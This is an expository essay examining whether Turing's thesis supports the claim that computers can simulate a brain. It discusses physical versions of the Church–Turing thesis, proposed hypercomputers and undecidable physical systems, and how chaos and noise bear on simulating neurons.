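Copeland holds that the 1936 thesis is only about human calculation. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he called it a "myth" that Turing's paper dealt with the limits of all machines. In the current version, he writes that there is no textual evidence that Turing would have accepted the claim Wolfram and Deutsch made, and that nobody knows what Turing would have said if asked.

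Andrew Hodges wrote in his biography of Turing that Turing had discovered a universal machine that could "take over the work of any machine". Copeland criticised this sentence, and Hodges (2002) defends it in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*. His best evidence is Church's 1937 review of Turing's paper. Church described computable sequences as those that a computing machine of finite size could write out, and he treated a human calculator as one kind of Turing machine. Church was supervising Turing's doctorate at the time, so Hodges doubts that he would have misrepresented Turing's views.

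Copeland replies that Church's summary wasn't quite accurate, because Turing never required his machines to occupy a finite space. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Church switched so easily between talking about people and talking about machines.

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (Vincent Müller, 2011) quotes two statements by Turing. In 1936 he wrote that a number is computable if "its decimal can be written down by a machine", and in 1947 he said that a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" were synonymous. The second quotation is weaker than it looks because, as Copeland points out, Turing had explained earlier in the same lecture that by "machine process" he meant one that his own type of machine could carry out. The "machine" in the 1936 quotation may also just be a Turing machine.

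Hodges and Copeland also disagree about the *oracle machines* that Turing described in 1939. These can consult an "oracle" that answers questions no Turing machine can settle. Copeland has cited them as machines more powerful than the universal Turing machine, and suggested in 1998 that research into building them could bring the biggest change in computing since 1948. Hodges replies that Turing introduced oracles to explore mathematical logic and said that an oracle "cannot be a machine". Hodges has the stronger argument on this point because of that statement by Turing.

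Even if Hodges and Müller are right about everything, Turing's thesis would cover only machines that calculate, not every physical system. Müller restricts it to step-by-step digital procedures, and thinks there is good reason to believe that analogue mechanisms could compute functions that Turing machines can't. Hodges says that nobody should assume the physical world is computable without investigating it. He thinks most of Turing's post-war work was meant to show that the brain's action is computable, but he treats the remark about Eddington in the 1951 lecture as a significant loophole. In his view, it is the only sentence in Turing's work that points towards a physical process that Turing machines might not be able to reproduce.

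### The Church–Turing fallacy

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for attempts to get a conclusion about minds or brains out of the 1936 thesis. A typical specimen runs:

- Turing showed that a computer can carry out any process that follows definite rules.
- The brain follows definite rules, namely the laws of physics.
- Therefore a computer can carry out any process that the brain does.

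The phrase "follows definite rules" means different things in the first line and the second. A clerk follows rules by reading instructions and carrying them out, whereas a brain follows the laws of physics only as Dreyfus's planets do. A law can also be definite without being computable. For example, the rule "print 1 if program number *n* eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever" fixes one correct answer for every *n*, but no Turing machine can produce all the answers.

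Philosophers on both sides of the debate about AI have reasoned in this way. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that Turing's results entail that a standard digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output function" (quoted in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry). The rule about stopping programs is a counterexample to this claim. John Searle, who denies that running a program is enough for having a mind, argued in 1992 that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. He assumed that some description of the brain breaks its activity into exact steps. Premise 3 is about whether an accurate enough description of that kind exists.

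Church, Turing and several other logicians defined calculation in very different ways, but all their definitions pick out the same functions. Allen Newell mistakenly took this agreement to show that there is a most general kind of machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that all the definitions were attempts to describe what a person can calculate by rote. Their agreement is good evidence that they describe this correctly, but it is not evidence about what other physical systems can do.

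The specimen argument can easily be made valid if its first premise is changed to say that a computer can simulate any process whose laws are computable, and its second to say that the laws governing the brain are computable. But the second premise is then a claim about physics and biology that Turing's theorems don't support.

"Turing's thesis" is therefore an accurate name for the claim about clerks, and at a stretch for a claim about machines that calculate step by step. It is the wrong name for the simulation claim, which Copeland calls the "Deutsch–Wolfram thesis" after the people who proposed it. For the existence-proof argument, the better Turing source is his 1951 lecture, where he argued that a computer could behave like a brain and said he believed it. But the lecture doesn't settle premise 3, because Turing gave no evidence there that a brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation,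 and he told his listeners they could reasonably doubt it.

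## Testing the simulation claim against physics

Neither Turing nor Deutsch proved premise 3, so evidence for or against it has to come from physics. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have proposed systems whose behavior no Turing machine could fully compute. Most of these proposals challenge a stronger claim than the one the existence-proof argument uses.

### Three claims of different strength

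In 2011 Piccinini distinguished a modest physical version of the Church–Turing thesis from a bold one. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) added a third, "super-bold" version in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*.

- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing device can compute.
- **Bold:** a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. This is the simulation claim.
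- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future.

Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses* that the super-bold version entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. The weaker versions don't entail the stronger ones. A device that computed something no Turing machine can would therefore refute all three versions, but a question that no program can answer might refute only the super-bold one.

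The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave "Is the solar system stable?" as an example of a question about the whole future. Stable here means that there is some distance the planets never exceed. A good enough simulation could show where the planets will be in a million or a billion years, but the answer also depends on where they will be at every later date.

The existence-proof argument doesn't depend on answering such questions. To match a person, a machine has to produce a reasonable next sentence. It doesn't have to work out whether that person, given an unlimited future, would ever say a particular word, which the person couldn't work out either. The argument also requires only that computers can simulate the brain, not every physical process.

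The modest version covers only physical processes that compute, so it supports the argument for human-level AI only if brains compute. Piccinini denies that planets compute their orbits, and a critic could similarly deny that neurons compute. Pitowsky treated every physical process as a computation, which makes the modest and bold versions the same.

### How a system can be easy to simulate and impossible to foresee

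Conway's Game of Life shows the difference between the bold and super-bold versions. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Every other cell is off at the next step.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and by the same reasoning the column becomes a row again one step later. Since the pattern has returned to its starting state, we know it will alternate between the row and the column forever.

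Other patterns are harder to foresee. According to Copeland and colleagues, some patterns of hundreds of thousands of cells behave like miniature universal Turing machines. Suppose somebody builds one in which a particular cell, the "lamp", comes on only if the program stops. A laptop can apply the same rules as before and report whether the lamp is on after a thousand steps or a million. But if the lamp is still off after a million steps, it might come on at the next one. Someone who keeps watching the simulation will eventually see the lamp come on if it ever does, but may never be able to rule that out.

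No cleverer method than watching can solve this in general, because of a theorem Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program stops on a given input. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. If D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H can't exist. A method that always settled the question about the lamp would amount to H, so it can't exist either. Questions that no program can answer correctly in every case are called *undecidable*.

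The result depends on the grid being infinite. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has only 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements. Within that many steps it must repeat an earlier arrangement, and from then on it loops. Anyone who watched for that long would know whether the lamp ever comes on.

For the same reason, nobody can refute the super-bold version just by pointing out that a laptop has finite memory. Copeland and Shagrir say that the super-bold version is partly a hypothesis that the universe can't supply unlimited memory. They consider a one-metre tape that fits infinitely many squares because each square is half the length of the one before. This would require endlessly divisible material, since the 34th square would already be narrower than a hydrogen atom.

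### Gandy's theorem

In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, set out to extend Turing's analysis of computation from clerks to machines. Unlike a clerk, a machine can change any number of parts at once, as the Game of Life does.

Gandy assumed that a machine's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. Together, these assumptions limit how many other parts can affect any one part in a single step. For example, if the smallest parts are a nanometre across and a step lasts 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, light travels about 300 nanometres per step, so only about 110 million parts are close enough to affect any given part.

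He expressed the idea of a machine in four principles:

1. The machine has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that takes each state to the next.
2. There is a limit to how deeply its states can nest parts within parts.
3. It is built from a limited number of types of basic part.
4. What happens to each part depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it. In the Game of Life, this is the cell's eight neighbours.

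Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine satisfying these principles can compute. Such machines are physical systems, so the theorem also supports the bold version for them.

Gandy deliberately left out analogue devices, whose quantities vary continuously. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir list other machines that the theorem doesn't cover. Some contain a random element. Others obey Newton's physics, which sets no speed limit and so allows a signal to cross any distance in one step. An accelerating machine could do its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so finish infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could determine whether any given program ever stops by running all of the program's steps in that time. The mathematician Brian Davies designed a machine that gets the same result by building ever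 smaller and faster copies of itself, which requires matter that can be divided without limit.

Gandy's exclusion of analogue devices matters more for premise 3 than these exotic machines do. The brain is usually described as having voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously, so his theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

In a 1993 manuscript, Gandy considered whether an analogue machine could determine which of the first million computer programs eventually stop. He claimed that nobody could design a machine to answer correctly for every program without already knowing an upper limit on how long the ones that stop will run. Anyone who knew that limit wouldn't need the analogue machine, because they could run each program up to the limit on an ordinary computer and conclude that any program still running will never stop.

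He offered this as a challenge, not a theorem. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that his proposed quantum device would produce the limit as part of its output, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Other researchers have criticised Kieu's design in detail, and Copeland and Shagrir regard the general question about analogue machines as open.

### Pour-El and Richards's wave

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published a result that challenges the bold version of the simulation claim. It concerns the ordinary wave equation, which describes how sound and similar waves spread in three dimensions.

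Their result depends on what it means for a function on continuous quantities to be computable. Copeland and Shagrir use a definition by the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, which has two conditions:

- **Sequences:** if a program can generate a list of input numbers, each to any chosen accuracy, then a program can also generate the list of outputs.
- **Continuity:** a program can work out how accurate an input must be to give an output of any chosen accuracy.

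Squaring a number between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. If two inputs differ by *d*, their squares differ by at most 2*d*, so knowing the input to within 0.0005 gives the output to within 0.001. Addition is computable too, even though adding two uncomputable numbers usually gives another uncomputable number. Piccinini had argued that transformations like this make the bold version false in a continuous world. Copeland and Shagrir reply that their bold version requires only simulation to a chosen accuracy, which the continuity condition makes possible.

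Pour-El and Richards found a starting wave that is computable but evolves into one that isn't, which violates the condition on sequences. This can happen because waves in three dimensions can focus. Suppose a wave starts at rest, with a height *f*(*r*) that depends only on the distance *r* from a central point, and travels at one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time *t* is then

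*f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*)

where *f*′ is the slope of the starting wave. The later height therefore depends on the earlier slope, and a program that can calculate a curve's height can't always calculate its slope. Ripples a millionth of a unit high hardly change the height of a curve, but if they are about six millionths of a unit long, their slope reaches 1. A mathematician can add ever finer ripples in a pattern that depends on which programs stop, so that the heights remain computable while the slope at a chosen point does not.

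The result threatens the bold and super-bold versions. It leaves the modest one alone if, as seems reasonable, a spreading wave isn't computing anything.

Pitowsky gave two reasons for thinking that the bold version survives. The starting wave is so complicated that it would hardly arise naturally, and physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal digits. His first reason is stronger, because the second concerns what people can measure, not what nature does. One could add that air and water consist of molecules, so they can't carry ripples much finer than the spacing between molecules. But Pitowsky also accepted that the example shows a physical law doesn't automatically turn computable conditions into computable results. Copeland and Shagrir regard it as an open question whether the required starting wave is physically possible.

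### A computer that runs forever and a traveller who doesn't wait

Pitowsky described a different kind of counterexample in a 1987 lecture. A mathematician wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, is true. He sets off in an accelerating satellite while his students, then their students, and so on without end, use a computer to check one case after another. The acceleration slows his time relative to theirs, so their endless search takes only a finite part of his life.

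István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest have worked out the most physically realistic design of this type. It uses a slowly rotating black hole and can settle whether any given program ever stops:

1. A traveller writes down 0, meaning "never stops", and sends the program to a computer on Earth.
2. The computer runs the program and will send a signal if it stops.
3. The traveller approaches the black hole. Gravity slows the traveller's clock relative to the Earth's, without limit.
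4. By some definite moment on the traveller's clock, the whole endless future of the Earth computer has already happened, and any signal has arrived.
5. If a signal came, the traveller changes the 0 to 1. Otherwise the 0 is correct.

Németi argues that because the black hole rotates, a traveller on a carefully chosen path would not be torn apart and could come out and use the answer.

Gandy's theorem doesn't rule this machine out, even though its two computers are ordinary and no signal travels faster than light. His first principle requires each state to follow from the one before, and this machine doesn't meet that requirement. When the program never stops, the final 0 depends on the Earth computer having sent no signal at any of infinitely many steps. There was no last step, so no state comes immediately before the 0.

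If the machine is physically possible, it refutes the bold and super-bold versions. It would also refute the modest version on several philosophical accounts of computing, but not on the classical account, in which a computer follows an algorithm step by step.

Besides a suitable black hole, the machine needs a computer on Earth that runs forever with unlimited memory and energy. In 1993 the philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out that a signal would gain energy as it fell towards the traveller, perhaps enough to destroy them. Németi's group has proposed solutions to these problems and suggests that people might "even build" such a computer one day, a suggestion that Copeland and Shagrir call highly controversial. The design is valuable mainly because it shows that general relativity doesn't obviously forbid uncomputable processes.

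### Mirrors and fluids that compute

Several other examples work like the lamp in the Game of Life. Each is a universal Turing machine built out of something physical, so by Turing's theorem some question about its unlimited future is undecidable. These examples are a problem only for the super-bold version, because a Turing machine can simulate another Turing machine.

In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle bouncing between flat and curved mirrors inside a square. The particle's position stores the tape of a Turing machine. The digits of one coordinate can represent the symbols to the left of the machine's head, and the digits of the other can represent the symbols to the right. Moving the head one step moves a digit from one coordinate to the other, which is equivalent to stretching the square in one direction and squeezing it in the other. The particle eventually enters a certain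 region if and only if the program stops.

The particle and mirrors have to be accurate without limit. Pitowsky calculates that predicting the position to within 1/2 after *k* rounds requires knowing the starting position to within 1/2^(*k*+1). If the square is a metre wide, that margin is smaller than a hydrogen atom after 33 rounds and smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, after 115. Physicists doubt that distance has its usual meaning below the Planck length.

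Moore also asked whether a flowing fluid could compute, and the mathematician Terence Tao raised the question again in 2016. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) describes a series of results showing that it can, at least in mathematics. A particle's starting point in the fluid encodes a program and its input, and the particle drifts into a certain region only if the program stops.

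Their first steady flows of this type, published in 2021, were in an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity (internal friction), filling a curved three-dimensional space. *From Navier-Stokes millennium-prize problem to soft matter computing* (2022) reports that if the fluid has viscosity, the same starting flow can simulate only finitely many steps of a computation. This suggested that viscosity might prevent undecidability in real fluids.

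In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) constructed steady fluid flows that can run any program, whatever the fluid's viscosity. They chose flows for which the viscous term in the equations is zero everywhere, so viscosity doesn't slow them. This required deforming the geometry of the space, in general by a large amount. The computation also depends on the flow carrying a particle along its path with perfect accuracy. Viscosity alone therefore doesn't rule out a fluid computer, but one is unlikely to occur in an ordinary flow such as a river or the blood in a vessel.

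### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable problem in physics is about a material's *spectral gap*, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In a gapless material, the possible energies form a continuous range starting from the lowest. The gap affects many of the material's properties at low temperatures.

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every description of the forces between neighbouring particles, whether the material has a gap. They designed a square grid of quantum particles whose forces depend on a whole number *n*. If a universal Turing machine stops on input *n*, the grid has a gap of at least 1, on a scale where no single interaction is stronger than 1. If the machine runs forever, the grid is gapless.

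To connect the two, they chose forces that make the grid's lowest-energy state contain a record of every step of the computation, and they added an energy penalty for stopping. A single penalty would become too small to matter as the grid grew, so they used a set of tiles whose pattern never repeats to mark out squares of many sizes, each with its own copy of the computation. The penalties from the copies that stop add up.

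The undecidability applies to a grid that grows without limit. For a grid of any fixed size, a computer could in principle calculate the gap from a finite table of numbers (a later section discusses how much computation this takes). But a grid can look gapless at every size anyone has checked and then suddenly develop a gap at a larger size, and no program can calculate that size for every *n*. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) conclude that the result doesn't refute the bold version, because a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each grid to any accuracy.

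Cubitt and colleagues called their models "highly artificial" and said they didn't know whether the result would survive small changes to the forces. Later researchers built a similar undecidable model from a one-dimensional chain of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that this later model is extremely fragile.

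In the one-dimensional model, special markers divide the chain into segments, each of which runs a copy of the computation. Creating a segment of *w* particles lowers the energy by at most 1/2^(2^*w*), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for five particles and less than 10⁻³⁰⁸ for ten. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia added a tiny amount of energy for every marker. However small this amount is, it exceeds the reduction from creating any segment above a certain length. A program can then determine whether the chain has a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length, so the problem becomes decidable.

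This result covers one family of chains and one type of disturbance, so the undecidability in the two-dimensional model may be more robust. But real materials always have small imperfections, and in these chains any imperfection of the right type, however small, removes the undecidability.

### The claim that nobody could simulate the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use results like these to argue that the universe can't be a computer simulation. If they were right, the bold version would be false. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

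1. A complete theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from them.
2. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any such system that is consistent and can express arithmetic. Some true statements in its language can't be derived from its axioms.
3. Computation therefore leaves out some truths about the physical world.
4. A simulation is a computation, so it can't reproduce the whole universe.

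They support step 2 with two related theorems. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin proved that it can't settle statements above a certain level of complexity.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse proving things about a system with running it. A computer can run the Game of Life by applying its rules at each step, without first determining whether a pattern will settle down. A theory of physics could likewise leave many questions about the universe unanswerable and still allow a computer to calculate each state from the one before. To show that a simulation is impossible, Faizal and colleagues would need to identify a physical process that can proceed only by solving an undecidable problem.

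This objection succeeds. Faizal and colleagues cite the spectral gap as support, but that result threatens only the super-bold version. The move from step 2 to step 3 also has a problem. In their formal definition, the truths that can't be derived are about the natural numbers. They say that these truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but don't derive this correspondence. They then add a "truth predicate" that certifies truths no algorithm can, and suppose that it is actualised in nature. That supposition already implies that nature is uncomputable. Part of their case for it comes from an argument about human mathematicians by John Lucas and Roger Penrose, which belongs with the discussion of whether brains can do something that computers can't.

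Redden himself commits the Church–Turing fallacy when he says that nobody has shown any machine more powerful than a Turing machine to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, so it can't rule out any physical process. His argument would be stronger if he relied only on the lack of evidence for such machines, which he also mentions.

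### Whether a brain could be a counterexample

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the modest, bold and super-bold versions are all open empirical hypotheses, and they know of no decisive evidence against any of them. But they point out that the bold and super-bold versions are false if the universe permits unlimited memory and genuine randomness, a possibility the next section discusses. In their 2019 article they write that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the super-bold version is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true.

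That verdict is fair for physics as a whole. The narrower claim that computers can simulate a brain is easier to defend, because a brain is small, warm and noisy and lasts for about a century at most.

Human lifetimes are limited, so none of the examples that depend on an unlimited future rule out simulating a brain. Even if a network of neurons worked like Moore's mirrors or the undecidable fluids, a simulation would only have to follow it until the person died. Whether a neuron will ever fire may be undecidable for an immortal brain with unlimited memory, but whether it will fire within a hundred years is decidable if a computer can simulate each step. The relativistic machine doesn't apply to brains because it needs a black hole and a computer that runs forever.

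Pour-El and Richards's wave becomes uncomputable after a finite time, so it needs a separate answer. To produce this effect, a brain would have to contain waves with structure at arbitrarily fine scales and focus them on a point without disturbing that structure. The constant thermal motion of molecules in brain tissue would swamp such fine ripples. Except where a nerve cell actively boosts its signals, voltage also spreads along it much as heat spreads along a metal bar, which smooths ripples out.

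The most brain-like proposal is a neural network whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described such networks in 1994, and Copeland and Shagrir list them among the imaginary machines that could outdo a Turing machine. A network of this kind can have an uncomputable number built into one of its connections and read off the number's digits as it runs. This works only if the connection holds infinitely many digits and the network can read them without error.

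*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) proves that even a small amount of noise is enough to "destroy" a system's ability to act as a universal Turing machine and to make the system's long-run statistics computable.

*Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) indicates that a noisy system can store little, because its memory grows only with the logarithm of its precision. Suppose a nerve cell's voltage varies over 100 millivolts with noise of about 0.1 millivolts. The voltage then has about a thousand distinguishable levels, enough to store ten binary digits. Making the noise a thousand times smaller would add only ten more digits. Moore's particle uses up about one digit per round, so a computer that stored its tape in this voltage would lose track of its computation after ten or twenty steps.

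The same line of research led to a conjecture, presented in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019). The conjecture is roughly that if a physical system can carry *M* bits of information from one moment to the next, an ordinary computer can simulate it using memory that grows only as a fixed power of *M*. If this is true, it applies to brains. But the supporting theorems are about idealised systems with particular kinds of noise, so applying them to neurons requires assuming that noise in the brain is similar enough.

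Uncomputable physics would also be less damaging to the brain-only claim than it seems for a more basic reason, which is that only an infinite set of questions can be uncomputable. If the set is finite, some program stores all the right answers, even if nobody knows which one. Suppose a person's senses deliver ten million bits a second for eighty years, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits in total. The number of possible lifetimes of experience is then 2 raised to that power, which is enormous but finite. A table could list a suitable human response to each, and a program that looked up the responses would count as a simulation in the sense used here, because it would reproduce the behaviour, whatever its internal steps.

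No computer could hold such a table, and premise 4 would be hard to believe of it. But because the table exists in principle, a critic who found an uncomputable process in the brain would still have to show that intelligence depends on unlimited precision or an unlimited lifetime to refute the brain-only claim. An uncomputable process could, however, prevent anyone from replacing the table with a short program that follows the brain's physical laws, which is the only kind of brain simulation anyone could hope to run. None of the counterexamples proposed so far gives a good reason to expect such a process in a brain.

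## Whether limited precision is enough: continuity, chaos and chance

A digital computer stores each quantity to a finite number of digits, but the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously, so a brain simulation has to round them. The brain-only claim would be false if intelligence depended on the digits lost in rounding.

### Turing's answer about the nervous system

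Turing considered this objection in 1950. He granted that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. But he argued that the interrogator in his test could not exploit this distinction between the nervous system and a discrete-state machine.

His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine of the period that worked with continuous quantities. If somebody asks it for π, it types an answer that is slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict exactly which answer that will be. The computer can still give the right sort of answer by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities:

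| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406 and are typically off by about 0.01. An interrogator who gets 3.15 from one machine and 3.14 from the other learns almost nothing about which machine is which.

An interrogator who asks for π repeatedly could tell the computer from the real analyser more easily than Turing allowed. If a worn gear makes the analyser read high all afternoon, its errors will all be in the same direction, while a computer that picks each answer independently will give some answers above π and some below. The program can correct this by simulating the effect of the worn gear. Turing's reply works only if the imitation reproduces the pattern of the errors as well as their size, but that is still much less demanding than getting every digit right.

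### Ten seconds of a double pendulum

According to the LessWrong post that attacks the existence-proof argument, a computer can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Premise 3 doesn't require perfection, but the example is still good because a double pendulum can be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Turing described a similar effect when he wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

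If two releases differ by a small amount *d*₀, then after *t* seconds they differ by about

*d* = *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*)

until the difference is as large as the motion itself. The number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the paths separate. Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues (1992), in *Chaos in a double pendulum*, measured it on a real pendulum by taking strobe photographs and reading off the angles by hand. They got about 7.5 per second, give or take 1.5, which means that an error doubles roughly every tenth of a second.

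Each extra binary digit (bit) in the starting angle halves the initial error, so cancelling a growth of e^(λ*t*) takes λ*t*/ln 2 extra bits. For ten seconds that is 7.5 × 10 / 0.693, or about 108 bits. Recording an angle to the nearest degree already takes 8 or 9 bits, which brings the total to around 117, plus a few more to absorb rounding. The computer needs this many bits for each of the four numbers that describe the pendulum (two angles and two speeds). This is very little storage, about the same for each number as the 120 bits that the words "double pendulum" take up in a text file.

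Ordinary software keeps 53 bits of precision and would be off by a degree after about four seconds, but a programmer can use more bits. The number needed rises in proportion to the time simulated, as it did with Moore's mirrors, so a whole hour would take about 39,000 bits per number, or 5 kilobytes.

Nobody can measure the starting angle to 117 bits. An error in it grows by a factor of e⁷⁵, or 4 × 10³², in ten seconds. Predicting the position of the tip of a 20-centimetre leg to within a degree after that time would require knowing where it started to within about 10⁻³⁵ metres, around the Planck length. Umar and Paley, in *A Study in Chaos*, filmed a pendulum of about this size at 240 frames a second, and their tracking software located its angles to within about one degree.

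The pendulum couldn't repeat its own path either, even if an experimenter could release it twice from exactly the same position. The random motion of molecules in the air and the metal disturbs a pendulum of this size by something like a billionth of a degree, and at the measured rate a disturbance that small grows to a full degree in under three seconds. The computer's inability to reproduce a particular run is therefore a limit that the pendulum shares.

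Chaos also depends on how the pendulum starts. Umar and Paley released the upper leg at different angles with the lower one hanging straight down. Similar release angles gave similar motions below about 50 degrees, but the motions from 70.2 and 70.3 degrees soon diverged. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, found that regular motion predominates at low and very high energies, with much chaotic motion in between.

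### Exact paths and typical paths

A simulation can aim to predict the path a particular pendulum will take, or to produce a path that such a pendulum could have taken. Chaos makes prediction hopeless after a few seconds, but it does little to prevent a simulation from producing a possible path.

The pendulum researchers relied on this. When Shinbrot and colleagues simulated an idealised version of their pendulum, they got a λ of 7.9, well within the uncertainty of the measured 7.5. Umar and Paley's simulation showed chaos setting in between 48 and 50 degrees, close to where it set in during their experiment. Neither simulation could have predicted where a real pendulum would be after ten seconds. UNLV's *A long-exposure photograph illustrating the double pendulum and chaos* shows the looping track of a light fixed to a pendulum's end, and explains that a slightly different start would give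 a track "wildly different in detail though qualitatively similar". Friction eventually leaves the pendulum hanging straight down in every run. Harvard's *Chaotic Pendulum*, which describes a lecture demonstration, quotes researchers who asked why anybody should bother with a real pendulum when numerical computation is so much faster.

To reproduce a person's intelligence, a simulation only has to behave as that person typically might, not exactly as they will. Suppose a stranger asks a woman the way to the station, and some trivial event among her neurons settles whether she says "left at the bank" or "it's past the bank, on your left". A simulation of her that gives the other sentence fails to predict her words, but its directions are just as good. Chaos would be a real problem for forecasting what she will say next Tuesday, but the existence-proof argument doesn't need that forecast.

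This changes what premise 3 has to mean. The first section described a simulation as giving the same outputs as the original within a tolerance. That standard is too strict for a chaotic or random system, because even a second copy of the system would fail it. The simulation should instead produce the same range of behaviour with about the same probabilities.

With careless rounding, a simulation can fail even this weaker standard. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping anything in front of the point. For almost every starting number, the results wander over the whole range forever. But in binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so a computer that starts from 0.1011 gets 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1, then 0, and stays at 0. With 53 digits, it reaches 0 in at most 53 steps, unlike any typical path. Filling the empty last place with a random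 digit at each step prevents this.

For some chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that a simulation with rounding errors stays close to a true path of the system that starts from a slightly different point. They have not proved this for brains. But brains are noisy, and the noise has much the same effect as adding random last digits to the numbers in a simulation.

### How noisy neurons are

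AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence about chaos in nervous systems, from single cells to whole brains. The fastest error growth it reports is in guinea pig cells from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. Uncertainty about the state of these cells doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The electrical activity of the whole brain is also clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The evidence for a normal waking brain is disputed, because scalp recordings look much the same whether the underlying activity is complicated chaos or noise.

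At the guinea pig rate, predicting one second of the cells' exact activity would take 100 to 200 extra bits, which a computer could easily store. The cells themselves are far less precise. In the previous section's example of a nerve cell, the noise was a thousandth of the voltage range. After ten doublings, which take a tenth of a second or less, the resulting uncertainty is as large as the whole range. The exact voltage then depends as much on random noise as on the cell's earlier activity. Connections between neurons add more randomness, since many synapses in the cortex often release no chemical signal when an impulse arrives.

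People can think well even though no brain follows the same path twice, so good thinking doesn't depend on the exact path. Someone who can do long division on Monday can still do it on Friday, after several nights' sleep and constant random molecular motion in the brain.

Nervous systems also make much fine detail unimportant. A rod cell in the human eye responds to a single photon, but the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until close to ten have arrived, so one stray event has little effect. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. The brain can reach this rhythm from many different starting points, so identifying the smell doesn't depend on the thirtieth digit of some voltage.

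The work on rabbits also suggests that chaos could be useful, since a chaotic system can switch quickly among many stored rhythms. AI Impacts mentions other proposed uses, such as making an animal unpredictable to others or quick to respond to new circumstances, but calls them more speculative. Even if a brain needs chaos for all these purposes, digital computers can produce it. The standard equations for a nerve cell, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on squid, have only four variables and behave chaotically for some settings. Researchers study that behaviour by running the equations on computers.

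AI Impacts identifies a real difference between brains and computers. Engineers design a bit to be firmly 0 or 1, so that small disturbances can't accumulate and the same program with the same input gives the same result. A brain seems to have nothing similar to stop molecular disturbances from affecting its behaviour. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out simulating one in the sense the argument needs. Molecular fluctuations carry no information about long division or the way to the station, so although they can affect which sensible thing a person says, they can't be the reason it is sensible.

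*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a blog post on a related dispute, points out that arguments from chaos against machine intelligence tend to rule out human intelligence as well. Its example is pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so twelve collisions multiply an error by more than 200 million. People can still play because they watch the ball and correct as they go.

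### Eddington's objection and the random element

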